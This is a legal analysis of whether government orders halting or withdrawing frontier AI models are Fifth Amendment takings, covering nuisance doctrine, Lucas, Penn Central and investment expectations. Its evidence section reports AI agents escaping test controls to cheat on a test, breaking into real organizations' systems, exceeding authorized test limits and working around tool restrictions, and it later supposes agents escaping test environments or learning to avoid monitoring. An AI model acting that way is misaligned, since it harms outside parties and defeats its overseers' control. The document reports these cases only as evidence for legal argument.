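The Maryland ruling and the recent federal ones are hard to reconcile. The federal rulings are more persuasive on deletion, since an owner who must destroy a thing loses every right in it, including the rights to keep it and give it away. But they come from a single trial judge. An order to delete weights might be a per se taking, and a developer would have a much stronger case against one than against a ban on sales.

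### Forcing disclosure

*Monsanto* suggests that an order to publish weights or detailed training methods could be a taking, since publication ends a trade secret. According to Musser, only *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) has struck down an entire statute on this ground. The Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and gave them no way to seek compensation. Two of the three First Circuit judges voted to invalidate it. One thought disclosure was a total loss of the property. The other thought the total-loss rule covered only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

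xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar argument in December 2025 against California's AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including the sources of their datasets and whether they contain personal information. It covers models released since January 2022. xAI argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets, whether the court treated it as a per se or a regulatory taking.

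Hattingh doubted that a summary would reveal much, since a company can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending in mid-June.

Hattingh also points out that a disclosure law destroys a secret rather than transferring it to the government, so disclosure resembles deletion more than it resembles the raisin program. California could add that disclosure is a condition of doing business there. That argument is weaker for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer decide to stay out of the state. These points would matter little under an ordinary halt or withdrawal order, which would not require the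 developer to publish anything.

### Forbidding use or sale

Courts are least likely to require payment when the owner keeps the property and loses only the right to sell it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), dealers in Native American artifacts challenged federal rules that banned the sale of feathers from eagles and other protected birds, even in objects made before the birds had legal protection. The Supreme Court found no taking. The dealers could no longer sell the objects, but they could still keep them, give them away, leave them to their heirs, or charge people to see them. The Court reasoned that an owner who loses one right out of many has not lost the property, and it was unwilling to base a taking on lost profits alone.

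A developer under a withdrawal order usually keeps more than the dealers in *Andrus* did. It can study the model and use it to write software or help train a successor, unless the order also forbids internal use. Under *Andrus*, a ban on selling access is a poor basis for a per se claim, but a court could still find a taking after considering the other facts under the *Penn Central* test.

#### Lucas's remark about worthless goods

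Justice Antonin Scalia appeared to go further in *Lucas*. Citing *Andrus*, he wrote that an owner of personal property should know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless," because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely. He said this applied at least to property whose only productive use was "sale or manufacture for sale."

If courts applied the remark literally, it would defeat most claims over a withdrawn model. But *Lucas* concerned land, so Scalia did not have to decide what owners of other property could expect. In *Horne*, the Court later held that the remark applied to regulation but not to seizures. Lower courts disagree about how much weight to give it. The Fourth Circuit relied on it in the Maryland case, while one judge in *Philip Morris* and the judge in Slide Fire's case were willing to apply the total-loss rule to intellectual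 property.

Scalia's qualification gives a developer another argument. A developer normally runs its model and charges for the replies instead of selling the model itself, much as a factory owner uses a machine. It may also use the model for its own engineering. But this argument undermines a claim of total loss. If the model is productive inside the company, a ban on outside sales has not made it worthless. The developer avoids this problem only if the order also bans internal use.

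The remark is therefore more persuasive as a warning that owners of commercial goods will rarely win than as a rule that they cannot.

#### TikTok's choice between sale and a ban

In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app to an owner outside the control of a foreign adversary or lose the American market. TikTok sued within weeks and argued, among other things, that the law took its property without payment. In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim because ByteDance could still sell the app, so its loss would not be total. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next month but considered only the free speech claim.

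In *TakeTok*, Marien compares the choice to an antitrust order that breaks up a monopoly, and argues that the government owes nothing for it. Marien also notes that companies have challenged export bans on software under the Free Speech and Due Process Clauses but not the Takings Clause, so there is little case law on orders like the one against Fable 5.

A sale can preserve much of an app's value, although a deadline may force the owner to accept a low price. An AI developer would have a similar problem if the government allowed its model back on the market only under an approved operator. The chance to sell the model would weaken a claim of total loss, but a court could still count the reduction in price as part of the developer's loss under *Penn Central*.

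### Where halt and withdrawal orders belong

Halt and withdrawal orders only restrict use, so neither is ordinarily a per se taking, and a court would apply the *Penn Central* test to either. The developer's best claim would be for the weights or checkpoint and the right to use them, with lost revenue as evidence of what that right was worth.

The wording of the order could change this. If the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic in its June 2026 letter to hand over Fable 5's weights, *Horne* would probably have required payment. A halt order that also required the developer to delete its checkpoints would raise the unsettled question from the bump-stock cases. An order that banned every use of a model, including use inside the company, would give a court reason to decide whether the total-loss rule applies to anything but land.

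These distinctions give officials a reason to prefer weaker measures. Someone could still steal a model's weights after it is withdrawn from the market. Deleting the weights would remove that risk, but the government is more likely to have to pay if it orders deletion than if it orders withdrawal.

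## Whether training or deploying a frontier model is a noxious use

A developer that can no longer sell its model has a takings claim only if it had a right to sell the model in the first place. No owner has a right to create a public nuisance, so the government would owe nothing for stopping one. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court described this nuisance defense as available in all takings claims, so the government could raise it even if the model kept some of its value.

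Several of Brandeis's premises fit an AI model reasonably well. A model can seem harmless at release and prove dangerous once someone finds a new use for it. The Fable 5 order ended after officials reassessed the risk, much as Brandeis thought a ban should end. His premise that the state makes no use of the property is less certain to hold. If officials banned public sales but kept the model for their own cyberdefense work, the order would start to look like an acquisition. The hardest premise to establish is that the developer is creating a nuisance.

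### What counts as a public nuisance

The Restatement (Second) of Torts defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public." Judges consider whether the conduct seriously affects public health or safety, whether a statute forbids it, and whether it has lasting effects that the defendant knew or should have known about. Unlike a private nuisance, a public nuisance need not interfere with anyone's use of land, so software on a server could qualify.

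Unreasonable interference is harder to define. Blumm's *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases and Their Environmental Significance* describes a doctrine that began close to strict liability and later became more lenient toward industry. Factories could defend themselves by showing that they suited their location or used the best available technology. In the mid-20th century, some courts began weighing the harm from an activity against its economic value. A court taking that approach would be unlikely to declare a general-purpose model a nuisance outright, since people use it mostly for harmless work. According to Anthropic, the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

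Lawyers have complained about the vagueness of nuisance law for over a century. Haynes Boone's *Nuisance Cases Against Energy Companies* quotes William Prosser, who oversaw the nuisance chapters of the second Restatement, calling nuisance law "a sort of legal garbage can." In a takings case, this vagueness should hurt the government more than the developer, because *Lucas* requires the government to identify the principle that forbids the use.

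The harm must also affect a public right. If hackers use a model to steal customer records from a thousand companies, some judges would treat the thefts as a thousand private injuries. An attack that contaminates drinking water or cuts off emergency calls is much closer to a traditional public nuisance.

#### When someone else misuses the model

A developer can reply that a criminal who uses its model causes the harm, just as a burglar, rather than the maker of the crowbar, causes a burglary. Makers of guns, lead paint and opioids have often made this argument when governments sued them, and state high courts have mostly been skeptical of the suits. Rhode Island's highest court rejected a claim against lead paint companies in 2008 because they no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. Oklahoma's threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 for similar reasons. But in 2017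 a California appeals court made paint companies pay to remove lead from homes because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger.

The control argument is much weaker for a model that runs on the developer's servers. A paint company can't see into a customer's nursery, but Anthropic processes every prompt, blocks some of them and can cut off a user. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control, so it could make the paint companies' argument more convincingly, even though nobody can withdraw its model after a disaster. A court might answer that the dangerous act was publishing the weights, which the developer did control.

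### How likely the harm must be

Under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, a court can stop a nuisance before it does any damage. Smith (2005), in *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, finds that plaintiffs rarely use it because they usually have to show a reasonable certainty or high probability of harm. In a 2003 case published by Illinois Courts, a trial judge temporarily blocked a planned hog farm after finding a "high probability" that it would injure the neighbors' health, even though the state had already given the farm a permit.

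Evidence of harm has to be specific. According to a summary by the Illinois State Bar Association, opponents of an Illinois sand mine lost the parts of their case that merely asserted irreparable harm, but could proceed with detailed allegations about round-the-clock digging and explosives. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic resembles the allegations that failed, because it gave no details of the threat. The government could add details in a takings suit, though some of them might be classified.

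A third Illinois case, like *Mahon*, involved ground that could sink above a coal mine. A company was burying toxic waste over an abandoned mine near the village of Wilsonville, and sinking ground could break open the site. According to ELR's *Wilsonville, Village of v. SCA Servs., Inc* (1981), a summary of the decision, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site, dig up the waste and restore the land, even though the company had followed its state permit.

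#### Unlikely but catastrophic harm

Most warnings about frontier AI concern events that are improbable in any given year but could kill huge numbers of people. A rule that requires a high probability of harm would exclude these events. Smith argues that judges should weigh the probability of an injury together with its magnitude. Justice Howard Ryan had earlier written similarly, in a concurrence in *Wilsonville*, that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is severe.

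The simplest version of this idea multiplies the probability of harm by the number of deaths. Suppose a waste site has an 80 percent chance of killing 10 people, and a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 8 for the waste site and 1,000 for the model, so a judge who used only this calculation would shut down the model first.

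Nobody knows whether the probability is really 1 in 10,000. If it is 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths falls from 1,000 to 1, and there is no record of past disasters to show which figure is closer. A government could also justify almost any order by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Judges would therefore need evidence of how the disaster would happen. That evidence would have to show that the model is able to cause the disaster, that its safeguards can fail, and that either someone is likely to exploit the failure or the model might act without anyone's direction.

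Courts have sometimes accepted evidence of this kind without proof of injury. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was releasing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior and the air. The federal appeals court found no proof that the fibers had hurt anyone and did not consider the danger imminent. It still required the company to end the discharges, on reasonable terms, because the potential threat to health was serious. But the company was also violating pollution statutes. Scientists also already knew that asbestos caused cancer in workers, and no comparable body of evidence exists for most AI disasters.

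In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a case about a federal waste statute, Judge Selya wrote that the threat must be near-term, though the harm itself may come later. A carcinogen released today is a near-term threat even if the cancer doesn't appear for 20 years. By the same reasoning, publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be a near-term threat even if no one misused them for years. A training run that might produce a dangerous model next spring is a more distant threat, because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet.

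These standards don't stop a government from halting a training run over a smaller risk, such as a 1 percent chance of disaster. Officials may have good reason to do so, and the order may be valid. But *Lucas* excuses payment only if a nuisance court could have issued the same order. If the risk is too small for that, the government may have to pay. That result seems fair if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but it would discourage officials from acting early on a danger that turns out to be real.

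### Evidence a government could offer

Until 2026 a government would have had to rely mostly on predictions. It can now cite incidents that the developers disclosed themselves.

The most serious incident involved OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests in July. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed."

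Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. One older model kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on how it and a partner had run the tests, and less on the models' tendencies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, added a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

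Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had worse results. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on Fable 5 were off. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 events the institute identified involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack and put several other systems off limits, so these events are harder to blame on a misunderstanding about the test.

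The two sides in a takings case could cite very different rates from these disclosures. One is nine runs out of 43, or 21 percent. The other comes from Anthropic's July review, which found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure measures the risk from a product on sale, because the testers had asked the models to hack something and removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same test.

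Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more useful for judging everyday risk because it includes the company's own internal use of Claude. The model exploited a software flaw, submitted a form it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, so these cases are better evidence of a tendency than of a public danger.

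Developers' risk statements also support both sides. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had dangerous coherent goals, but it had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the company's finding that, in certain tests, two models had knowingly helped in small ways with efforts toward chemical weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from its models' own actions as low but not negligible.

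A judge would probably take such admissions seriously because they go against the company's interest. But most of the public evidence exists only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to look for it, and developers would have a reason to investigate and publish less if courts used their admissions to deny compensation.

### Training and deployment pose different dangers

Training takes place inside data centers, and adjusting numbers in a computer's memory does not by itself harm anyone. A government defending a halt order would have to point to harm that could occur during the run or that the finished model could cause later.

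A system might act while it is still in training. OpenAI's agents did this in May and June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. They reached the internet and exchanged messages during training runs in which OpenAI had meant to prevent both, and their activity later helped knock out an internal service. No outsider appears to have suffered harm from the training runs themselves. But the episode makes it harder for a developer to argue that a model can't affect anyone until it goes on sale.

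Thieves could also steal a checkpoint. Nineteenth-century courts sometimes treated gunpowder stored in a town as a nuisance before it exploded, and a poorly guarded file of dangerous weights is a plausible modern equivalent. But the obvious remedy is better security, just as a court that could order a company to move its gunpowder would have little reason to stop the company from making it.

If the government is worried only about what customers will do with the finished model, it could let the run continue and block the release. Halting the run makes more sense if the model would be dangerous even in the developer's own hands, for example because the developer could not contain it. OpenAI gave that worry some support when, after the July incident, it paused part of the training of its latest models to strengthen security. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.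 A government could cite the pause to show that stopping was a reasonable precaution. The developer could answer that companies already stop training when they need to.

Deployment exposes the public directly, including to misuse by anyone who can get past the safeguards, so its harm is easier to foresee than the harm from training. The government also has more ways to reduce that harm without a ban, such as requiring a new filter or limiting who can use the model. These options would count against an order to withdraw the model altogether.

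### Four cases

#### A narrow jailbreak

The Fable 5 dispute is the weakest of the four cases for the government. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report, called the supposed jailbreak "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

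The government could argue that a narrow jailbreak is a sign that more serious ones will follow, and that hostile states are trying to get access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a White House claim that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked the access without any threat of export controls. The incident is a reason to worry about Anthropic's choice of customers, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was dangerous. A court applying nuisance law would probably have required a fix and left the model online.

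#### A model that helps make a pathogen

Suppose tests show a model can guide someone without much training through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. The potential harm is vast, and it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A court applying a sliding scale could accept a fairly low probability of that harm. The government would still have to show that the model adds something important to what a determined person could learn elsewhere.

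The quality of the safeguards would probably decide this case. If filters reliably block dangerous requests, selling the model is not a nuisance, even though selling it without them might be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows how an ordinary mistake can undermine that defense. For 11 months, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 people who were rating the model's answers. This doesn't prove that any of them sought help with a weapon, but it gives a government a reason to ask for more than the developer's assurance that its filters work.

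An order keeping the model offline would therefore have a good chance of qualifying as nuisance abatement, but only until the developer fixed the filters.

#### A model that breaks widely used encryption

Banks, hospitals and governments all depend on a few encryption methods. If a model could break one of them quickly and cheaply, anyone with access to it could read private messages or forge payments. Such a model would come close to interfering with a right everyone shares, and little of the harm would be speculative once someone had demonstrated the attack.

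But withdrawing the model would not erase an attack that someone had already written down, and defenders might need the same model to find and repair vulnerable systems. The nuisance would most likely be giving the public access to the attack. A court could stop that by ordering the developer to block the relevant requests, leaving most of the model's business intact. The danger would also shrink as organizations moved to new encryption, so the case for an order would weaken with time, as Brandeis's premise requires.

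#### An agent that escapes a test environment

The government's argument for a halt order is strongest when the danger is a model's escape. The system itself harms strangers, without a criminal's involvement, so the developer can't blame someone else for misusing its product. After the disclosures of 2026, the developer also can't easily dismiss an escape as fantasy. If a model had repeatedly broken out of its test environment and its developer planned to train a more capable version under the same controls, a judge could reasonably find a high probability of further break-ins.

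Further break-ins would less clearly justify stopping the whole run. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it later adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A court might therefore let training continue with that monitoring in place. A full halt would be easier to defend if the developer had refused to add the monitoring, or if the agents had learned to avoid it.

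### Rivals with the same capability

In June, Anthropic replied mainly that other companies were selling models that could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. It added that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

Holmes made a similar argument about the Kohler Act, whose exemptions he took as a sign that the public interest in stopping subsidence was limited. A government that removes one model and leaves equally capable ones on sale raises the same doubt about how dangerous it thinks the capability is. The comparison is imperfect because the Act's exemptions were permanent, whereas officials in June may not have reached the other companies yet, and *Hadacheck* allowed Los Angeles to start with one brickyard. Needing more time to reach the other companies would be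 a reasonable explanation for a few weeks but hard to believe after a year.

Anthropic's argument is better than Holmes's in one respect. A ban on mining under one house protects the family inside even if houses elsewhere collapse, but banning one model protects almost nobody if an attacker can switch to another the same afternoon.

The argument works only for capabilities that are actually interchangeable. Anthropic compared the models on the tasks in Amazon's report, so it is unclear whether the other models matched Fable on harder ones. The argument also offers little help to a developer whose agents might escape. Each such system adds its own danger, as each factory on a river adds its own waste, and courts have long refused to excuse one polluter because others were polluting too.

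A delay may still be useful even where rivals will catch up. OpenAI predicted in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities behind its incident. A delay of a few months could give hospitals and utilities time to repair their systems, which would justify a short order better than a permanent one.

### Which law would already forbid the use

To avoid paying, the government must base its order on a rule that already existed in law. State nuisance law is the most natural source, and a federal agency can rely on it too. Under *Lucas*, the government must prove that ordinary nuisance principles, applied to the facts, would forbid the activity. It does not need an identical earlier case, which matters because no court appears to have held that training or offering a general-purpose model is a public nuisance. The government could probably prove this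 for an agent that keeps breaking into other people's computers, but probably not for Fable 5.

Federal law can also limit an owner's rights. In *M & J Coal v. United States* (1995), federal officials had restricted mining that was causing dangerous subsidence. The Federal Circuit found no taking because the company had acquired its coal after Congress banned mining in ways that endangered the public, so it had never owned a right to mine that way.

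Export law is a weaker basis for the same argument. It gave the Commerce Department power to require a license for Fable 5, but no license requirement applied specifically to the model until the June letter. A power to forbid something later is different from an existing ban. If every broad grant of power to an agency counted as a limit on ownership, the government could avoid the *Lucas* requirement with one vague statute.

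The new AI safety laws mostly regulate how developers manage risk. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* describes the federal framework planned under a June 2026 executive order as voluntary, so it would not prohibit anything. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. A developer that ignored its own framework would violate the law, and a government could cite the violation as evidence of unreasonable conduct. But the statute doesn't ban any particular model or training run.

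A licensing law would give the government a stronger defense against takings claims. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a system in which a developer would need separate approval to train a model, release its weights, or offer access over the internet. They advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If such a law barred deployment before a model passed a safety review, a developer whose model failed would have a weak takings claim, because it would never have had the right to deploy the model. The law would help the government less against a developer whose model was already on the market when the law passed.

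## Investment-backed expectations and national-security orders

A developer that could lawfully sell its model can still lose under the *Penn Central* test if it should have foreseen the order. One of the test's three factors is how far the government interfered with the owner's investment-backed expectations. For an AI developer, this depends heavily on when it invested. A company that began training a model in 2024 invested when there was almost no AI-specific law, while a company that starts now knows that the Commerce Department has already forced two models offline. Recovering for a national-security order is even harder, because courts have rarely made the government pay the economic cost of defending the country.

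### What an owner may count on

Courts ask what a reasonable company would have expected, regardless of what this particular company hoped. In *Monsanto*, the pesticide case, Justice Blackmun wrote that the expectation must be more than a "unilateral expectation or an abstract need."

A company in a heavily regulated industry has to expect the rules to tighten. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), the trustees of a shared pension plan and an employer challenged a federal statute that charged employers for leaving such a plan. Congress had regulated these plans for years, and the Supreme Court held that businesses in a regulated field cannot object when the legislature strengthens the rules to achieve their original aim.

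In *Appolo Fuels v. United States* (2004), which a coal company lost, the Federal Circuit turned this rule into three questions. The court asks whether the industry was highly regulated, whether the company knew when it invested about the problem that led to the new restriction, and whether it could have anticipated that kind of restriction.

The rule has limits, because a company may expect new regulations without having to expect every possible one. The owners in *Cienega Gardens* were among the most closely regulated landlords, but the Federal Circuit held that they could reasonably rely on their right to leave the program after 20 years.

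In *Monsanto*, the Court found a protected expectation only for data the company submitted while a statute promised secrecy. For earlier data, Blackmun pointed to the lack of any promise and to the long history of public concern about pesticides. No statute has promised AI developers that they may train or sell models, so the government could argue that they are in Monsanto's position before 1972. The comparison is imperfect because Monsanto was giving the government its data to get a registration. Anthropic needed no permission to release Fable 5, and a missing promise matters less when a company is doing what the law already allows than when it is asking for a license.

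#### Palazzolo and the later owner

Notice of an existing rule does not automatically defeat a takings claim, the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). Palazzolo's company had owned the wetlands since 1959, and he became the owner in 1978, after the state had adopted rules protecting salt marshes. Rhode Island's highest court held that he could not challenge rules older than his title. Justice Kennedy wrote for the US Supreme Court that this would let a state "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause." A government could pass a harsh rule and owe nothing to anyone who acquired property afterward.

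The justices disagreed on how much an earlier rule should still count. Justice O'Connor thought courts should consider it along with the other *Penn Central* factors. Justice Scalia would have ignored it unless it was one of the background principles that limit every owner's title. Lower courts have generally followed O'Connor, and Palazzolo lost when his case went back to Rhode Island.

Kennedy's argument is strongest for property that existed before the rule. The marsh was there in 1959, and the state restricted it later. But a company that trains a model after a rule takes effect chooses to create it knowing about the rule. *Palazzolo* would therefore help the buyer of an existing model more than a developer that starts a new one.

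### The date of the investment

A developer pays for a frontier model over a long period. It may order chips years ahead, and the training run can last months. A court would probably ask when the company committed most of the money for that particular model, and for Fable 5 that must have been before the June 2026 order.

#### Before any frontier-AI statute

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American statute dealt specifically with frontier models. Federal policy had changed direction more than once. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. In January 2025 his administration published a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. President Trump revoked the reporting order that same month, and the Commerce Department dropped the export rule in May, before companies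 had to comply.

A developer could argue that the government had considered controlling model weights and decided against it. Officials could reply that the abandoned rule was a warning. The developer's argument is stronger for investments made just after the rule was withdrawn, although a company that had seen two policy reversals in two years could not reasonably rule out another.

The government could also point to 2018, when Congress told Commerce to identify emerging technologies that needed export controls. Commerce's first list of candidates, published that November, included artificial intelligence. But the list covered a whole field of research, and nothing in it suggested that Commerce might restrict customers' access to a commercial chatbot.

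A developer would do badly on the Federal Circuit's second question, which is whether the company knew about the problem. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought future AI might produce biological weapons that could threaten millions. Anthropic could not plausibly say that a safety order took it by surprise, although a company can foresee a danger without foreseeing that it will bear the whole cost of the government's response.

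#### After SB 53

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and does not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. The government could invoke *Connolly* and argue that once a legislature starts regulating a field, companies should expect more regulation. Amodei's essay supports that argument because it describes transparency laws, including SB 53, as a way to gather evidence for later legislation aimed at the most serious risks.

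This would be a good answer to a developer that objected to a stricter California statute, but a weaker one to a developer that received a federal export letter, because a state disclosure law gives little indication of what the Commerce Department will do. Frontier AI, with one recent disclosure statute, is also far less regulated than pensions or pesticides.

#### After the Fable 5 order

Days after the shutdown, David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." He argued that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. That argument is hindsight when applied to money spent before June 12, but it is plainly right about money spent afterward, since every developer now knows that the government can take a model off the market within hours.

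But the government withdrew the order after 18 days. A developer could reasonably conclude that such orders are possible but short, and that a company with good evidence can get one lifted. It could still argue that it did not expect a two-year ban.

It would also be odd if one uncompensated order reduced what the government owed for the next. Kennedy described this problem in *Lucas* as an "inherent tendency towards circularity". If courts protect only what owners expect, and owners expect only what courts protect, the government can shrink property rights just by acting. *Palazzolo* partly solves the problem, because under it a court cannot treat the June order as a complete defense to every later claim.

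#### After the federal review arrangements

Trump's executive order on AI security, issued in early June 2026, set up a framework for the government to test AI models before release. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes the framework as relying on developers to volunteer their models. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticizes the order for not making the framework mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

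By October the arrangement had become more like a permit system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it "de facto" licensing and notes that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The rule for regulated industries depends on notice, and an unpublished framework gives very little notice to a company that has not seen it. A developer that has joined the program is in a weaker position, because if it accepted terms that let officials object to a release, it cannot easily claim that it counted on releasing the model regardless. But if officials tested the model and cleared it in writing, the developer could strengthen its claim by comparing that assurance with the promise of secrecy in *Monsanto*. The government would answer that clearing a model on the evidence then available is not a promise to ignore new evidence,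 and that answer would probably succeed if a serious new danger had emerged.

#### Foreign customers

A developer always has weaker expectations about foreign sales than about domestic ones. The Supreme Court wrote in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The Federal Circuit relied on this principle in *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996) when it rejected a takings claim by companies that had lost permits to import Chinese arms.

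The principle matters for the Fable 5 order because the order's terms covered only exports and foreign persons. If a court counted only those lost sales, Anthropic would have a weak claim. It has a better claim for the American customers it cut off because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones.

### What Anthropic has said about government power

Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments." Amodei goes further in his essay, comparing frontier models to airplanes and proposing that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it fails high safety standards. In a post about a donation to the political group Public First Action, Anthropic also calls for governments to have a way to slow or block dangerous deployments.

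A government lawyer would quote these lines, which make it hard for Anthropic to argue that it is outrageous for a government to withdraw an unsafe model. But each one is a proposal for a new law, and asking Congress to create a power suggests, if anything, that the power does not yet exist. Anthropic wanted the power to come from a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and said that the June order did not meet that standard. Amodei would limit the power to four kinds of risk, require testing by a qualified third party first, and include protection against political favoritism.

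The statements would hurt Anthropic much more if Congress enacted something close to its proposal. A developer that lost its model under a process it had lobbied for would have trouble claiming that the process upset its expectations. It could still ask for compensation, since supporting a law does not mean agreeing to bear its whole cost.

#### The risk factors

A company must disclose its risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the political risks.

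The most relevant passage of the prospectus concerns the June order. In an earlier copy seen by Reuters, Anthropic told investors that similar actions could occur again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) points to a further warning that future rules could limit the deployment of models.

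These warnings came too late to help the government show what Anthropic expected when it paid for Fable 5. If Anthropic starts training a model in 2027, they would be good evidence that it anticipated such an order.

Lawyers also write risk factors broadly, because investors may sue over a risk that the company left out. A prospectus may warn about earthquakes without implying that the company expects one, and a developer can foresee an order while believing that the government would have to pay for it. Anthropic's wording partly supports this reading. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's concern about "disproportionate regulatory action," and a company would probably not call regulatory action disproportionate if it considered it a normal part of its business.

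On balance, the expectations factor should favor a developer that had finished paying for its model before June 2026 and had received no warning about it. The factor would be roughly neutral for a model begun soon after the Fable 5 order, and it would favor the government once a public statute makes release conditional on a safety review.

### The gold mines: *Central Eureka*

The closest precedent for a halt order is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The government had shut down gold mining, a lawful industry that nobody considered dangerous, because it wanted the industry's workers and machinery for other work.

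In 1941 the United States was short of copper and other nonferrous metals, and of the equipment to mine them. Officials classified gold mines as nonessential and gave them the lowest priority for supplies. By March 1942 the mines in the case could use only the machinery they already had. Copper mines then ran short of skilled labor, and the only available experienced miners were working in gold mines.

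On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which gave nonessential gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop all work except basic upkeep. The Board exempted small mines and allowed appeals for unreasonable hardship. It did not take possession of any mine or require owners to sell their equipment, although it soon restricted whom they could sell to. The order lasted until June 30, 1945, almost 33 months.

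#### The claim in the lower court

The first mine owner to sue, in 1950, lost without a trial. Another company, Idaho Maryland Mines, got further by alleging in detail that the order was arbitrary and had no rational connection to the war. By then the six-year deadline to sue had passed for many other owners, so Congress gave them an extra year.

The Court of Claims, a predecessor of today's Court of Federal Claims, found a taking in six companies' cases, with two judges dissenting. It rejected three other claims because those companies had not shown that they could have kept mining without the order. A developer would likewise have to prove that it could have continued its training run without the halt order, which it could not do if it had already run out of chips or money.

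#### Burton and Harlan

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need them or their gold. It wanted only to stop them from using up equipment and labor. The number of gold miners who moved to copper and similar mines was "disappointingly small," but Burton found that officials had made a careful decision for proper reasons. He accepted *Mahon*'s rule that a regulation can go too far, but wrote that the Court had seldom applied it in wartime because temporary economic restrictions are "insignificant" beside the uncompensated loss of life and freedom in war.

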